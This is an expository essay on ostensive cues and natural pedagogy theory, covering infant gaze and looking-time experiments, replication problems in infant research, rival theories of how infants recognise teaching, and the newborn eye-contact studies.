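# Ostensive cues and how a learner detects that it is being taught

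## What an ostensive cue is and why a learner needs one

An ostensive cue is a signal, such as eye contact or the use of someone's name, that one person gives to show another that she is addressing them and that a message follows. The idea comes from the philosophy of language. Developmental psychologists adopted it to explain how babies, who cannot yet follow speech, might notice that someone is trying to teach them. Engineers face a similar problem when they build machines that learn by watching people. Psychologists still disagree about whether infants treat these signals as special or just look harder at anyone who does something striking.

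Suppose an adult opens a milk carton to pour herself a drink while a child at the table watches. Later she picks up another carton, looks at the child, says his name, and opens it slowly, pausing after she folds back the flaps. Her hands may move in almost the same way both times. The first time, the child can conclude that she wanted milk and that this carton is now open. The second time, he can conclude more: that she wants him to know something, that it concerns how cartons like this open, and that the part with the pause is probably the part to remember. *Natural pedagogy* (Csibra and Gergely, 2009) uses the carton example to argue that a single demonstration can teach someone how to open "that kind of container" and not just the one on the table.

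The child can draw the stronger conclusion because a person who only wants milk has no reason to slow down or check that a child is looking. *Demonstration and Pantomime in the Evolution of Teaching* lists four marks of a demonstration: the demonstrator really performs the task, makes sure that the learner attends, intends the learner to perceive the right actions in the right order, and slows or exaggerates some of those actions. A child can observe three of these but has to infer the demonstrator's intention.

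### The problem that teaching shortens

A learner sees an event happen once, in one place, with particular objects, but what it learns is useful only if it carries over to other occasions. Philosophers call this the induction problem. When the adult opened her carton, she was standing by the fridge, humming and using her left hand. The carton was blue, and she folded the flaps back before she pulled. The learner can't tell from the event alone which of these details will matter next time.

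If the event has ten such features and any of them might be necessary for the carton to open, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible sets of necessary features. One successful opening is consistent with all of them. A learner who only watches can rule out a feature when he sees a carton open without it, so he has to wait to see one opened without humming, one opened with the right hand and one opened away from the fridge. This may take a long time if the adult always hums.

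Real children don't start from 1,024 equally likely options, of course. Anyone with a little physical sense will discount the humming. But physical sense helps least when an action is cognitively opaque, meaning that an observer cannot see its purpose or its working by watching, and a lot of what people pass on to each other is like that. Csibra and Gergely speculate that toolmaking confronted early humans with exactly this sort of material, and that communication between expert and novice evolved as a way around it. The expert already knows which features matter, so she can pick them out for the novice, who no longer needs a run of varied examples. The short-cut has a price, which they acknowledge: the learner depends on a teacher who is cooperative and means well. (She had better be right, too.)

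### Informative and communicative intentions

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic analysis of a communicator's intentions. *Recognizing Communicative Intentions in Infancy* (Csibra, 2010) summarizes it as three intentions. A communicator intends to produce some response in her audience, intends the audience to recognize that intention, and intends the recognition to be the basis on which the audience responds. By contrast, a single intention, to have milk in the glass, normally explains why someone pours milk.

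Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, who set out relevance theory in 1986, recast Grice's insight as a pair of intentions. An informative intention is the intention to have someone learn a particular thing. A communicative intention is the intention to have that person recognize the informative intention. The adult with the slow carton has both. She wants the child to learn about the flaps, and she wants him to see that she wants this.

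A communicator can have an informative intention without a communicative one. For example, a parent whose child hates being taught might open the carton slowly in plain view while pretending not to notice him. Csibra discusses such cases as covert communication. A communicator can't have a communicative intention alone, because it has to be about some informative intention. But the recipient can recognize that someone is trying to tell him something before he knows what it is. Csibra's example is a foreign speaker who is plainly addressing you in a language you don't understand. In his account, the listener sets up a placeholder, "there is something she wants me to know", and fills it in afterwards if he can. *Meaning as mentalization* (Forgács, 2024) adds that recognizing the informative intention means understanding the message, while fulfilling it means believing the message. A child may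 fully understand what an adult is showing him and still not believe it.

An ostensive cue makes the communicative intention plain. On Csibra's account, it has to convey only that its source has something to communicate and whom the message is for. Because neither of these varies from one message to the next, a fixed signal can convey both, perhaps even one that newborns recognize without training. The learner must work out the content, which does vary, from the action that follows. Ordinary speech is a poor cue for babies, since most of the talk they hear is meant for someone else and they cannot use the words to find out. Csibra's three candidates are eye contact, infant-directed speech (the higher, more varied intonation that adults use with babies) and contingent reactivity (responding in turn to what the baby does). According to natural pedagogy, the theory Csibra developed with György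 Gergely, babies who notice such a cue look for what the adult is referring to and take what they learn about it as general knowledge.

The placeholder is a fairly rich hypothesis about what goes on in the listener's head. A baby could benefit from all three signals without attributing an intention to anybody, just by paying more attention to people who look at him and talk to him in a certain way.

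### Keyhole and intended recognition

Computer scientists arrived at a similar distinction. In *Beyond question answering* (1982), Cohen, Perrault and Allen proposed systems that would recognize a user's unstated plans and respond helpfully to them. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, credits them with naming two kinds of plan recognition, the task of inferring what someone is trying to do from their actions. In keyhole recognition, the observer infers the plan of a person who is not trying to be understood, as if watching through a keyhole. In intended recognition, the observer can assume that the person is arranging her actions to make her intentions clear.

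An example from Kautz shows how little an observer can infer through the keyhole. Somebody gets a gun. In Kautz's toy world only two plans involve a gun, hunting and robbing a bank, so the observer can conclude only that the person is doing one or the other. Then she goes to a bank. Even this doesn't prove a robbery, because she may be cashing a check on the way to a hunting trip. To conclude that she is robbing the bank, the observer has to assume that everything he saw belongs to a single plan.

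When someone intends to communicate, the observer can also assume that she chose her actions so that he could tell what she meant. Someone who wanted to tell a friend about a hunting trip would not just hold up a gun if the friend might think she meant a bank robbery. If she shows only the gun, she presumably thinks it is enough, so what she leaves out is also informative.

Definitions of intended recognition differ. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (2013) defines it by purpose, meaning that the agent intends others to understand her actions. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) defines it by awareness, meaning that the agent knows about the observer and usually cooperates, and adds a category of obstructed recognition for agents who know and deliberately get in the way. The two definitions conflict in a very common situation, when an adult knows that a child is watching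 but pours her milk exactly as she would alone. Purpose matters more to a learner than awareness, so this is a keyhole case. The 2020 paper also treats agents who don't care about the observer as keyhole cases. According to the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), the vast majority of plan recognition methods assume a keyhole case in which the agent is unaware of the one modelling her.

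A learner needs some view on whether he is being taught, because the same movement can support different lessons. Suppose the adult wipes the rim of the milk carton with her thumb. If she is just getting herself some milk, there was probably a drip. If she is showing the child how to open cartons, wiping may be part of the method. The child can't decide between these explanations by watching her thumb more closely. He doesn't need to reach a firm verdict before he learns anything, since he could keep both possibilities open and weigh them by their probabilities.

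The child can make two kinds of mistake. He may take an incidental action, which the adult performed for its own purpose, for a teaching act, which she performed so that he would learn from it. He then learns a false rule, such as that every carton must be wiped. Or he may take a teaching act for an incidental action. If the adult shakes the carton first, as one should with some drinks, the child may skip that step because he can't see the point of it. A learner who needs little evidence that he is being taught will make more mistakes of the first kind, and one who needs a lot will miss more lessons. Ostensive cues make this tradeoff less severe because they are evidence from outside the action itself, and people seldom call a child's name by accident. Some mistakes remain because parents also look fondly at their children when they aren't teaching, such as while doing the dishes.

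### How researchers measure what a baby expects

Babies can't follow instructions or explain themselves, so experimenters mostly watch their eyes. In a typical session, the baby sits on a caregiver's lap while a researcher presents pictures, sounds or a live actor and records whether the baby looks longer at one thing than another, reaches for it or turns away.

Looking time is the most familiar measure. In a common design, the researcher shows a baby two events in succession, one that fits an expectation the baby may have and one that violates it. The researcher then compares how long the same baby looks at each, because some babies look longer at everything. In *Statistical Treatment of Looking-Time Data*, Csibra, Hernik and colleagues (2016) analysed 47 experiments of their own and 149 published ones. They estimated that in a typical successful experiment babies look about 58% longer at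 one event than at the other, say 16 seconds against 10. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, list surprise, interest, confusion and preference as possible reasons for the longer look, and say that the tasks rarely let anyone tell them apart. Babies sometimes prefer the familiar to the new, and Kosie (2023) describes the causes of these preferences as poorly understood.

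The first eye movement is a quicker measure, and researchers use it to study gaze following, which is looking where another agent has turned to look. Senju and Csibra (2008), in *Gaze following in human infants depends on communicative signals*, showed six-month-olds videos of a woman sitting between two toys who turned her head towards one of them. An eye-tracker recorded where the baby's eyes went first when they left her face. A look to the toy she had turned to counts as congruent (c), and a look to the other toy as incongruent (i). The difference score is

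d = (c − i) / (c + i)

Each baby saw six videos. A baby who looks at the toy the woman looks at in four videos, at the other toy in one, and only at her face in the sixth scores (4 − 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.6. A baby who always follows her gaze scores 1, one who always looks at the other toy scores −1, and one with no tendency either way scores around 0. Researchers then test whether the group's average score is reliably above zero, which is how Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014) define gaze following in *Is ostension any more than attention?*

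The score is coarse when a baby has few usable trials. Senju and Csibra kept any baby with at least three, and with exactly three the only possible scores are −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, so a single stray glance changes the score by two thirds of a point. Some researchers use c − i without dividing, as in *Social and emotional contexts predict the development of gaze following*, where scores run from −6 to 6. On that scale the baby above gets 3, and so does a baby with three usable trials who followed the gaze every time, although their divided scores are 0.6 and 1. Raw scores from the two kinds of study are therefore not comparable.

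### Small samples and failed replications

Senju and Csibra had ten babies in each condition. They tested 61 babies to get 40 usable ones across two experiments, and most of those excluded had not paid enough attention. Numbers like these are normal. According to *Sample Size, Statistical Power, and False Conclusions in Infant Looking-Time Research*, recruiting and testing babies is difficult, expensive and slow, many looking-time studies have 8 to 12 babies per group, and groups of more than 24 are uncommon. Most published studies therefore have low power, meaning a low probability of detecting a real effect.

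Csibra and colleagues estimate that a typical effect is an average difference two thirds as large as its standard deviation. They calculate that an experiment needs at least 12 babies for an effect of that size to reach statistical significance. With exactly 12, an experiment would still miss a real effect of that size nearly half the time, because roughly half of all samples show a weaker effect than the true one. The typical effect may also be smaller than they estimate because, as they point out, journals are less likely to publish experiments that found little.

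All this makes a failed replication harder to interpret. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* reports two attempts, with 24 babies each, to repeat a study in which 12 of 16 babies had responded as predicted. If 12 in 16 were the true rate, each attempt had a 77% chance of finding the effect and the pooled sample had a 96% chance, but neither attempt found it. The effect could still be real and just smaller, because 16 babies are rarely enough to estimate the true rate. Small samples also make it hard to plan a new study. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* based its sample size of 24 on a pilot with eight babies and an earlier result from twelve.

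Larger studies help, up to a point. The ManyBabies consortium, a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiment together, tested the related claim that babies prefer a character who helps another up a hill to one who hinders it. The 37 laboratories tested 1,018 babies and kept data from 567. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports that 49.34% of these preferred the helper, about what chance would give. This is strong evidence against a large effect in that procedure at that age, but weaker evidence that babies have no such preference at all. McMillan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the preference was missing, the procedure was unsuitable, or the COVID-19 pandemic had some effect.

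The result can also depend on the measure. Ciftci, Kominsky and Csibra (2025), in *Do infants use cues of saliva-sharing to infer close relationships?*, repeated a study of 20 babies with 50. The babies watched one actress share an orange slice with a puppet and another roll a ball to it, and then the puppet cried. As in the original study, the babies looked longer at the actress who had shared the orange, but this time they showed no tendency to look at her first.

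Claims about ostensive cues usually take the form "babies do this after a cue and not without one". The second part is an extra weakness because it rests on a null result, often from ten or so babies. Ten babies who show no significant gaze following may still be following gaze a little. A replication can therefore count against such a claim by finding either that babies don't respond to the cue or that they respond just as well when nobody has addressed them.

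## Natural pedagogy theory and the theories that compete with it

Csibra and Gergely claim that infants learn differently when someone addresses them, so testing natural pedagogy theory requires comparing infants who are addressed with infants who are not. In *Social learning and social cognition* (2006), they proposed that humans are adapted to teach and to learn from teachers. They argued that this adaptation requires neither language nor a high-level theory of mind (the ability to reason about what other people think). In *Natural pedagogy* (2009), they divided an infant's readiness to be taught into sensitivity to ostensive cues, a referential expectation and a genericity bias. Several critics accept that infants are sensitive to ostensive cues but reject the genericity bias.

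### Three claims of rising strength

The weakest claim is that babies prefer to attend to people who give ostensive cues. A baby with only this sensitivity would enjoy eye contact but expect nothing to follow from it. Csibra and Gergely think some of the sensitivity is probably innate, because a baby may have to recognize an act as communication before he can interpret anything else about it, and he can hardly learn to do that from messages he doesn't yet recognize.

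A baby with a referential expectation also looks for the thing the adult is communicating about. He doesn't understand words yet, and he would recognize a mime of a spoon only if he already knew spoons, so the adult has to point at the thing, hold it up or look at it. In *György Gergely replies to Marion Vorms and Olivier Morin*, a blog post from late 2010, Gergely separates two meanings of "referential". In the broad sense, every communicative act refers to some message the recipient has to work out. In the narrow sense, the baby expects a gesture towards a particular object and follows it. Gergely adds that the baby presumes the message will be new and relevant to him.

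Because of the genericity bias, the baby takes a message to hold for other objects of the same kind, other people or other occasions unless something in the situation narrows it. If an adult greets a baby and then makes a disgusted face at a bowl of olives, the baby should conclude that olives are nasty. If he sees her make the face without being greeted, he should conclude that she doesn't like them. Csibra and Gergely say that this claim above all separates their theory from its competitors.

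Evidence that babies follow an adult's gaze only after eye contact does not by itself support the stronger claim that they draw general conclusions from what they see there.

### The argument from opaque tools

Csibra and Gergely's account of how this readiness evolved begins with toolmaking. When someone knocks down fruit with a stick, an observer can see what the stick is for. But at some point early humans began to use tools to make other tools. Someone might spend an afternoon shaping a stone that would only be used later, to scrape the shaft of a spear. An observer who saw only the shaping could not tell what the stone was for or which blows mattered. If he copied just the steps he understood, he would leave out some that the tool needed, and his children would learn a poorer version of the method.

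In a 2011 paper that Scott-Phillips (2022) quotes in *Biological adaptations for cultural transmission?*, Csibra and Gergely described societies with increasingly sophisticated artefacts and "longer and longer means-end sequences". Experts could keep such skills intact by marking the important steps, provided novices took notice. Natural selection would then favour children who noticed when an adult was demonstrating something and took the lesson to apply generally. Csibra and Gergely don't think ordinary communication would have been enough, because a system that evolved for messages about the here and now would not lead experts to show general knowledge or novices to expect it.

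This argument does not fit easily with the order of events. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (2017) points out that human culture must have become unusually complex before the special capacities for teaching evolved. People were therefore passing on at least some opaque skills without them. The philosopher Kim Sterelny has made a similar argument that fits this order better. He suggests that traditions could become important without any change in individual minds, and that mutations which made learning from parents more reliable would then spread. On this view, people could already pass on skills by other means, and teaching would have made the transmission more accurate.

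Experiments with modern toolmakers don't settle much. Brandl, Mace and Heyes (2023), in *The cultural evolution of teaching*, cite one study in which people passed on stone-tool skills more efficiently by talking and three that found no such benefit. These studies also bear mainly on the value of speech, whereas Csibra and Gergely's argument is mostly about teaching by showing.

The age of the learners is another difficulty for the toolmaking story. Scott-Phillips argues that an adaptation should appear at the stage of life when it is useful, and babies don't make tools. Babies respond to cues well before they show any learning from them, and Csibra and Gergely regard this as a sign that the responses are a basic adaptation. One could add that babies have to learn about spoons and words long before they learn to make anything. Still, the toolmaking story better explains why an eight-year-old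 should heed a teacher than why a newborn should.

Csibra and Gergely also argue that natural pedagogy is unique to humans, because they know of no other animal that communicates general knowledge about kinds of things. Adult meerkats teach their pups by bringing them dead or disabled scorpions to practise on, but this doesn't involve communication. Bees tell each other where food is, which isn't general knowledge. Csibra and Gergely say that finding an animal that does communicate such knowledge wouldn't refute their theory, because a similar adaptation could evolve twice. Human uniqueness is weak evidence for a genetic adaptation in any case, since literacy is also unique to humans and, as Brandl and colleagues point out, is a product of cultural evolution.

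### How a baby could recognize a communicative intention

The philosopher Pierre Jacob, in *The scope of natural pedagogy theory (I)*, explains why it seems implausible that a baby recognizes communication at all. On Sperber and Wilson's analysis, a baby who fully understood the adult with the milk carton would have to think something like "she *intends* me to *recognize* that she *intends* me to *know* that the flaps fold back." Adults lose track of sentences like that, which nest four mental states one inside another. Jacob calls such a thought a fourth-order metarepresentation.

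Csibra proposes a placeholder, "there is something she wants me to know", which avoids the problem because the baby never has to hold the whole nested thought in mind at once. The baby can decode the cue as a driver stops at a red light, without thinking about the traffic department's intentions, and work out the message afterwards.

Csibra sets three conditions for a cue that could work from birth. The cue must single out the baby as the addressee, be perceptible to a newborn, and make the baby turn toward the source of the cue. Eye contact meets the first condition because only the person being looked at can detect it. Contingent reactivity takes longer to detect. Csibra compares the baby to a prisoner in solitary confinement who hears tapping in the wall and wonders whether it is a message or mice. The prisoner knocks, and if the tapping stops while he knocks and then resumes, someone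 is probably there.

Babies can learn other ostensive cues later. A baby's own name, for instance, tends to occur with eye contact and infant-directed speech, so he can learn to treat it as a cue long before he knows that it refers to him. Because cues occur together, he can also adjust his rough inborn settings to the faces and voices around him.

If Csibra is right, babies can learn from teachers without first learning to read minds. Forgács writes that the theory "sidesteps the issue of mindreading". Csibra and Gergely suggested in 2006 that recognizing that someone is communicating could even help a child learn about minds.

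It is less clear that the baby recognizes an intention, since he might treat eye contact just as a reliable sign that something interesting comes next. Csibra acknowledged in 2010 that he knew of no study that had tested whether infants connect the cue to a further intention or just expect more information from the same place. He called his own reading a plausible hypothesis.

Heyes (2016), in *Natural Pedagogy and Cultural Pedagogy*, notes that critics have raised opposite objections to natural pedagogy theory. The philosophers Nakao and Andrews objected in 2014 that it relies too much on automatic processes, while others complained that it credits babies with inferences beyond their abilities. Heyes instead reads the theory as a claim about what babies' responses to ostensive cues are for. The mechanism behind a baby's liking for infant-directed speech could then be little more than a reflex.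 This reading makes the theory easier to defend, but Csibra doesn't seem to want it. He argues that babies do have a concept of communicative intention, though a limited one that they can apply only when they are the addressee.

### Why trust the teacher?

A baby who knows that someone is addressing him doesn't yet know whether to believe that person. *Disruption of Epistemic Trust in Borderline Personality Disorder* (2025) uses the term "epistemic trust" for the capacity to regard what others communicate as reliable, personally meaningful and applicable in other contexts. A child who sees a hammer for the first time needs some of this trust, because he would struggle to work out its use alone, but too much trust would be a disadvantage.

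If ostensive cues work like a code, they give a child little protection against being misled. Csibra argues that the cues are not just for bonding with parents, since babies respond to them from strangers and even from objects. But if anyone can give the cue, a baby can't use it to tell good teachers from bad ones. A stranger who wants to mislead a child can smile and say the child's name as easily as a parent can.

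Heyes regards "blind trust" as one of the theory's real insights. Other researchers had tried to explain human culture by clever reasoning, whereas natural pedagogy suggests that children gain a lot by accepting what they are taught, even when it makes no sense to them. But this trust has limits. Pinkham and Jaswal found in 2011 that 18-month-olds who had already discovered how to switch on a lamp by hand did not copy an adult who switched it on with her head, even though she addressed them.

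Nakao and Andrews, and later Heyes, count this result against the theory, because a child who prefers his own discoveries will not pass on inherited wisdom intact. The result may be less damaging than they suggest. The child didn't need help with the lamp, and checking lessons against his own experience gives him some defence against a bad teacher. He remains vulnerable when learning opaque skills, because he can't check them this way.

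### Attention and reward

The attention account explains the effects of ostensive cues without appealing to communicative intentions. Eye contact, a high voice or the sound of his name makes a baby look at an adult's face. If he is looking at her face when she turns her head, he will probably notice the turn, and his eyes will tend to follow it. He may also learn more about whatever he sees next, simply because he is alert. Anything else that draws as much attention to the same face at the same moment should therefore work as well, even if it isn't addressed to anyone.

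Heyes adds that an expressive face can also distract. In one study, seven-month-olds followed an adult's gaze more readily when her face was neutral than when it was happy or sad, even though a person showing emotion is, if anything, more likely to be communicating.

Csibra replies that his theory already includes attention, because an addressee has to look at the communicator to get the message, but he doubts that attention is the full explanation. Babies smile at people who make eye contact with them, for example, but not at a flash of light. This is a fair objection to the simplest attention account, but not to one that adds affection. Csibra objects to a bonding explanation because babies respond to unfamiliar people too. But a bonding mechanism might be indiscriminate at first, especially in a baby who mostly meets people who look after him.

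Chris Moore and Valerie Corkum proposed in 1994 that babies learn gaze following through general learning mechanisms. Triesch, Deák and colleagues later built reinforcement-learning models in which a simulated infant acquires it from rewards. Real babies like looking at interesting things, and adults tend to look at interesting things. A baby whose eyes happen to move the way his mother's did will therefore find something worth seeing more often than chance. In the simplest learning rule of this type, he updates the value V that he expects from following her gaze after each attempt:

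V ← V + α(r − V)

Here r is the reward, say 1 if he sees something interesting and 0 if he doesn't, and α is the speed of learning. If V starts at 0 and α is 0.1, one success raises V to 0.1 and a second raises it to 0.19. After many attempts, V hovers around the proportion of them that succeeded.

The rule can also produce the pattern that natural pedagogy predicts. Suppose that a baby who follows a head turn is rewarded 60% of the time after eye contact and 30% of the time without it, and that continuing to look at the adult's face is worth 0.4 of that reward. A baby who learns the two cases separately and picks the better option will follow the adult's gaze only after eye contact. Heyes makes this argument without the numbers, saying that babies could easily learn that a person who has just looked at them is more likely to look at something interesting. So even if every replication found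 that six-month-olds follow gaze more with a cue than without one, this would not show that babies expect a message. Better tests would use newborns, who have had almost no time to learn, or babies whose parents' gaze is just as informative without eye contact.

Csibra argues that if babies like ostensive cues because the cues are rewarding, we still need to explain why they are rewarding from birth, even though they neither feed nor protect the baby. He suggests that babies value them because they signal that information will follow. This argument doesn't undermine Moore and Corkum's proposal, which needs only interesting sights to be rewarding.

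### Communication for shared goals

Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who studies apes and children, traces communication to cooperation rather than teaching. As Gergely summarizes this view, communication evolved to keep partners informed while they pursue a goal together. For example, two people moving a log need to know who is lifting which end and when. Most of what they tell each other is about that log at that moment, and it matters only because both want the log moved.

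The view's obvious advantage is that much communication, even with small children, is like this. It also fits hiding games, where one-year-olds use an adult's pointing to find a toy. The gesture means "the toy is in there", and a child who took it as a general lesson about boxes would miss the purpose of the game. Csibra reasonably cites the same finding as evidence of referential expectation, but it doesn't support a genericity bias.

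According to *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy*, Tomasello and colleagues define teaching by the teacher's intention that another individual learn something. They hold that children start to learn from instruction at about four, when they can understand that other people have false beliefs. If babies treat demonstrations as lessons before their first birthday, either that age is much too late or what babies do is not instructed learning in Tomasello's sense.

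Csibra and Gergely accept that people also communicate to cooperate, gossip and manipulate each other. Their theory and Tomasello's can both explain how a baby finds a hidden toy. The two theories differ over what he does when an adult addresses him and no joint activity gives the message a purpose. Csibra and Gergely expect him to generalize from the message, but on Tomasello's view he has no particular reason to.

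### Pupils made by culture

Heyes asks of each part of the theory whether infants reliably show it, whether it is a genetic adaptation, and whether it evolved for teaching in particular. She finds no part that passes all three tests.

Heyes accepts that human babies are drawn, probably from birth, to things that respond to them, a cue called contingent reactivity. In 2006 Csibra and Gergely had argued that this attraction serves learning and not bonding, because young birds bond with their mothers without it, but later experiments contradicted them. Newly hatched bobwhite quail were more likely to approach a maternal call if they had heard it in response to their own distress calls, even when the call came from another species, which they would not normally prefer. Since nobody teaches quail chicks in the human sense, Heyes concludes that the attraction is an old adaptation for social bonding.

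She treats infant-directed speech similarly. When researchers compared it with emotional speech between adults, rather than the flat speech most studies had used, only its higher pitch stood out. Babies may like high voices or hear them better. Adults may also learn to use them. In one experiment, mothers raised their pitch when their four-month-olds rewarded them with happier behaviour. Many animals respond to eye contact, and newborns may prefer faces in general.

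In place of natural pedagogy, Heyes proposes "cultural pedagogy". On this account, children inherit general preferences for people and for events that respond to them, along with powerful but ordinary learning abilities. Adults then teach them how to learn from teaching, often without meaning to. For example, a baby learns to follow her mother's gaze because her mother looks at interesting things, and a girl learns to copy her father because he smiles when she does. Older experiments support the claim about copying. When adults praised children for copying some novel actions, the children began to copy others that had earned no praise.

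This is a serious alternative, but the comparison with other animals proves less than Heyes suggests. Evolution often puts existing traits to new uses, and Csibra points out that the same signal can mean different things to different species. Eye contact, for example, is a threat to many mammals. The important question is what the animal expects after the signal, and a quail chick's preference for a responsive call doesn't show that. Heyes also shows that babies could learn a response more often than she shows that they do learn it. In her favour, the theory she criticizes has the same gap, because a response that appears early is not necessarily inherited.

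Brandl and colleagues extend the cultural account from pupils to teachers. They call teaching a "cognitive gadget", a mental skill that cultural evolution has shaped and that each child builds from general abilities by taking part in teaching. They predict that children who never experienced teaching would not learn to teach, or would do so only in the simple ways seen in other animals, but nobody could ethically test this.

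Their main evidence is that adults teach in very different ways across cultures. They acknowledge that an instinct that responds to local conditions could also produce this variation, and they rely on it only together with other evidence, such as the importance of general abilities in teaching. Even if they are right about teachers, babies could still inherit a readiness to learn from teaching.

### Is there a genericity bias at all?

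In late 2010 the Cognition and Culture blog held a "Pedagogy Week", in which Marion Vorms and Olivier Morin questioned the theory and Gergely answered them. Most of the argument was about the genericity bias.

Vorms questioned how the theory explains a well-known search error. A baby watches an adult hide a toy several times in container A, then watches her hide it in container B, and still searches in A. Csibra and Gergely think the baby has mistaken the game for a lesson. Vorms objected that the hiding fits several general lessons. Gergely, in *György Gergely on genericity*, suggests one of them, that toys of this kind belong in A. He calls the error an "illusion of being taught" and compares it to an optical illusion, where a rare mistake reveals how the system works. He may be right, but Vorms's objection still has some force, because the theory explains the error too easily if a critic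 can pick the lesson after seeing where the baby searched.

In *Is human communication biased?*, Morin objects that a real bias toward general readings would do harm. A biased listener who is told that there is bread on the table today may conclude that there is always bread on the table. The bias does less damage if it operates only when a general and a particular reading are equally likely, but Morin still can't see how it helps, since most communication isn't generic, even between mother and child. He also objects that the theory doesn't specify which situations favour a general reading.

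Gergely replies that the bias is flexible, and that the baby chooses the most general reading that fits everything else he knows. Suppose his mother gets his attention, points at the hot stove and looks frightened. The widest reading is that stoves are dangerous to everyone, but he has often seen her use the stove. He therefore settles on something like "stoves are dangerous for children", which is narrower but still more general than "my mother is afraid of this stove right now". Such flexibility would prevent the worst mistakes, but it makes the theory harder to test, because its predictions depend on what each baby knows.

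Whether the bias would pay depends on how costly the different mistakes are. Let g be the proportion of ambiguous messages that really are general, m the cost of missing a general lesson, and f the cost of learning a false one. Assuming general lessons is the better policy if

g × m > (1 − g) × f

If 20 out of 100 ambiguous messages are general, a listener who always assumes generality will be wrong 80 times, and one who never does will be wrong 20 times. The bias is still worth having if missing a lesson is more than four times as harmful as learning a false one. Neither Gergely nor Morin estimates these harms. Gergely argues that the errors the bias causes are rare and temporary and its benefits large, while Morin sees no reason to think that missing a general lesson is so much worse.

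Dan Sperber offered a simpler explanation in the comments. When someone deliberately shows you something, they imply that it is worth your attention. A tourist may ignore the clouds over his hotel until a local points at them, and then he understands that it might rain. Children have a lot to learn and can use general facts repeatedly, so a general lesson will often be the most relevant interpretation of what an adult shows them. On this view, ordinary communication and a strong interest in learning are enough, without any special bias.

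Gergely asked why, in that case, children don't draw the same general conclusions when nobody addresses them, since the information would be just as useful. Sperber answered that the information would be less reliable. Someone who sees one animal of an unfamiliar species hop may reasonably conclude that the species hops, but someone who sees one limp shouldn't conclude that the species limps. A single observation often doesn't justify a general belief, but a communicator who presents the observation as worth knowing gives the child some assurance that it does.

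Davie Yoon, who had run one of the experiments in question, wondered whether the two explanations differ. She imagined one planet whose inhabitants have the interest in learning that Sperber proposed and another whose inhabitants have the bias that Gergely proposed, and asked whether a visitor would notice a difference. Sperber thought the planet with the bias would either be no different, in which case the bias is an unnecessary assumption, or have more misunderstandings.

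Gergely thought he had evidence of such misunderstandings. He cited work by Hanna Marno in which adults had to spot any change in an array of objects. After a woman made eye contact and pointed, the adults were worse at noticing that an object had moved, even though its location mattered for the task. This is the right kind of evidence, because people guided by relevance should attend to whatever the task requires. But it comes from adults and is open to other explanations, such as a change in where they looked.

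Twelve years later, Scott-Phillips similarly demanded that supporters of a special adaptation show when it makes people behave differently from ordinary communicators. He thinks babies' tendency to interpret what they are shown as general knowledge is a by-product of ordinary human communication, which spreads culture without having evolved to, just as human bodies spread diseases. In 2009, Csibra and Gergely had listed as an open question whether the biases form a specialized system or reflect the basic design of human communication. Sperber was tempted to absorb their theory into his own.

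### What the theories predict

The table compares the theories. Their defenders have not stated every prediction, so some entries are inferences from the mechanism each theory proposes.

| Theory | Newborns | Cues that attract attention without addressing anyone | Generalization | Other cultures | Other species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pedagogy (Csibra and Gergely) | Prefer ostensive cues from birth | Draw a look but create no expectation of a message | Stronger when someone addresses the baby, sometimes even when a particular fact matters more | Adults everywhere demonstrate things to children, though few give Western-style lessons | May notice eye contact but don't expect a general lesson; dogs may expect a message |
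| Attention account | Look at whatever is striking, including some ostensive cues | Work as well as ostensive cues if they draw equal attention to the same person | No extra effect of being addressed once attention is equal | Effects depend on what catches a baby's attention locally | Similar effects in any animal that watches faces and follows gaze |
| Reward learning (Moore and Corkum; Triesch and colleagues) | Do not follow gaze until they have learned to | Work if they have predicted interesting sights in the past | No specific prediction | Gaze following depends on how often it pays off | Any animal with similar learning and experience can acquire it |
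| Shared goals (Tomasello) | No special readiness for lessons | Create no expectation of a message | Babies read messages as being about the present activity | Communication for joint activities everywhere | Other animals lack the human motive to share goals |
| Cultural pedagogy (Heyes) | Prefer faces, high voices and things that respond to them | Work in young babies, less well once babies learn which cues matter | Grows with experience of teaching and of rewards for copying | Responses vary with how adults treat children | Share the inborn preferences and can learn some of the same responses from people |
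| Relevance theory (Sperber; Scott-Phillips) | No specific prediction | Draw attention but do not imply that anything is worth knowing | General when that is the most relevant reading, particular when it is not | The same process of interpretation everywhere, with different content | No other species communicates in this overtly intentional way |

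## Experiments on whether infants notice that they are being addressed

Babies' preference for people who give ostensive cues is the best-supported part of natural pedagogy, but several rival theories also allow for it. How closely the preference fits the situation of being addressed matters more, because a baby who simply likes dark spots on a pale background will spend a lot of time looking at people who are looking at him, and so will a baby who notices eye contact.

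### Eye contact

The best-known test is Teresa Farroni and colleagues' *Eye contact detection in humans from birth* (2002). An experimenter held newborns two to five days old in front of a screen showing two photographs of the same face, one looking at the baby and the other looking to the side. According to HealthDay's *Here's Looking at You, Kid* (2002), all 17 babies turned more often to the face that looked at them, and all but two looked at it longer. If newborns had no preference, at least 15 of 17 would look longer at the direct gaze in only about one in 850 samples. The researchers also recorded the brain activity of 15 four-month-olds and found a stronger response to the direct gaze, in a signal that reflects face processing in adults.

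Farroni (2006), in *Factors influencing newborns' preference for faces with eye contact*, found the preference again, but only when the face was upright and the head straight. This fits a fairly crude mechanism, since a mother who glances sideways at her baby is addressing him just as much as one who faces him squarely.

In *Newborns' preference for face-relevant stimuli*, Farroni, Johnson and colleagues (2005) looked for the visual features that attract newborns. They showed babies up to a week old a head shape with three squares for the eyes and mouth, next to the same shape with the arrangement of squares upside down. The babies looked longer at the upright version when the squares were black on white, but showed no preference when the squares were white on black. When the researchers put a small black square inside each white one, like a pupil, the preference returned. With photographs,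 15 of 16 babies looked longer at an upright face than at an inverted one, but only 9 of 15 did with photographic negatives.

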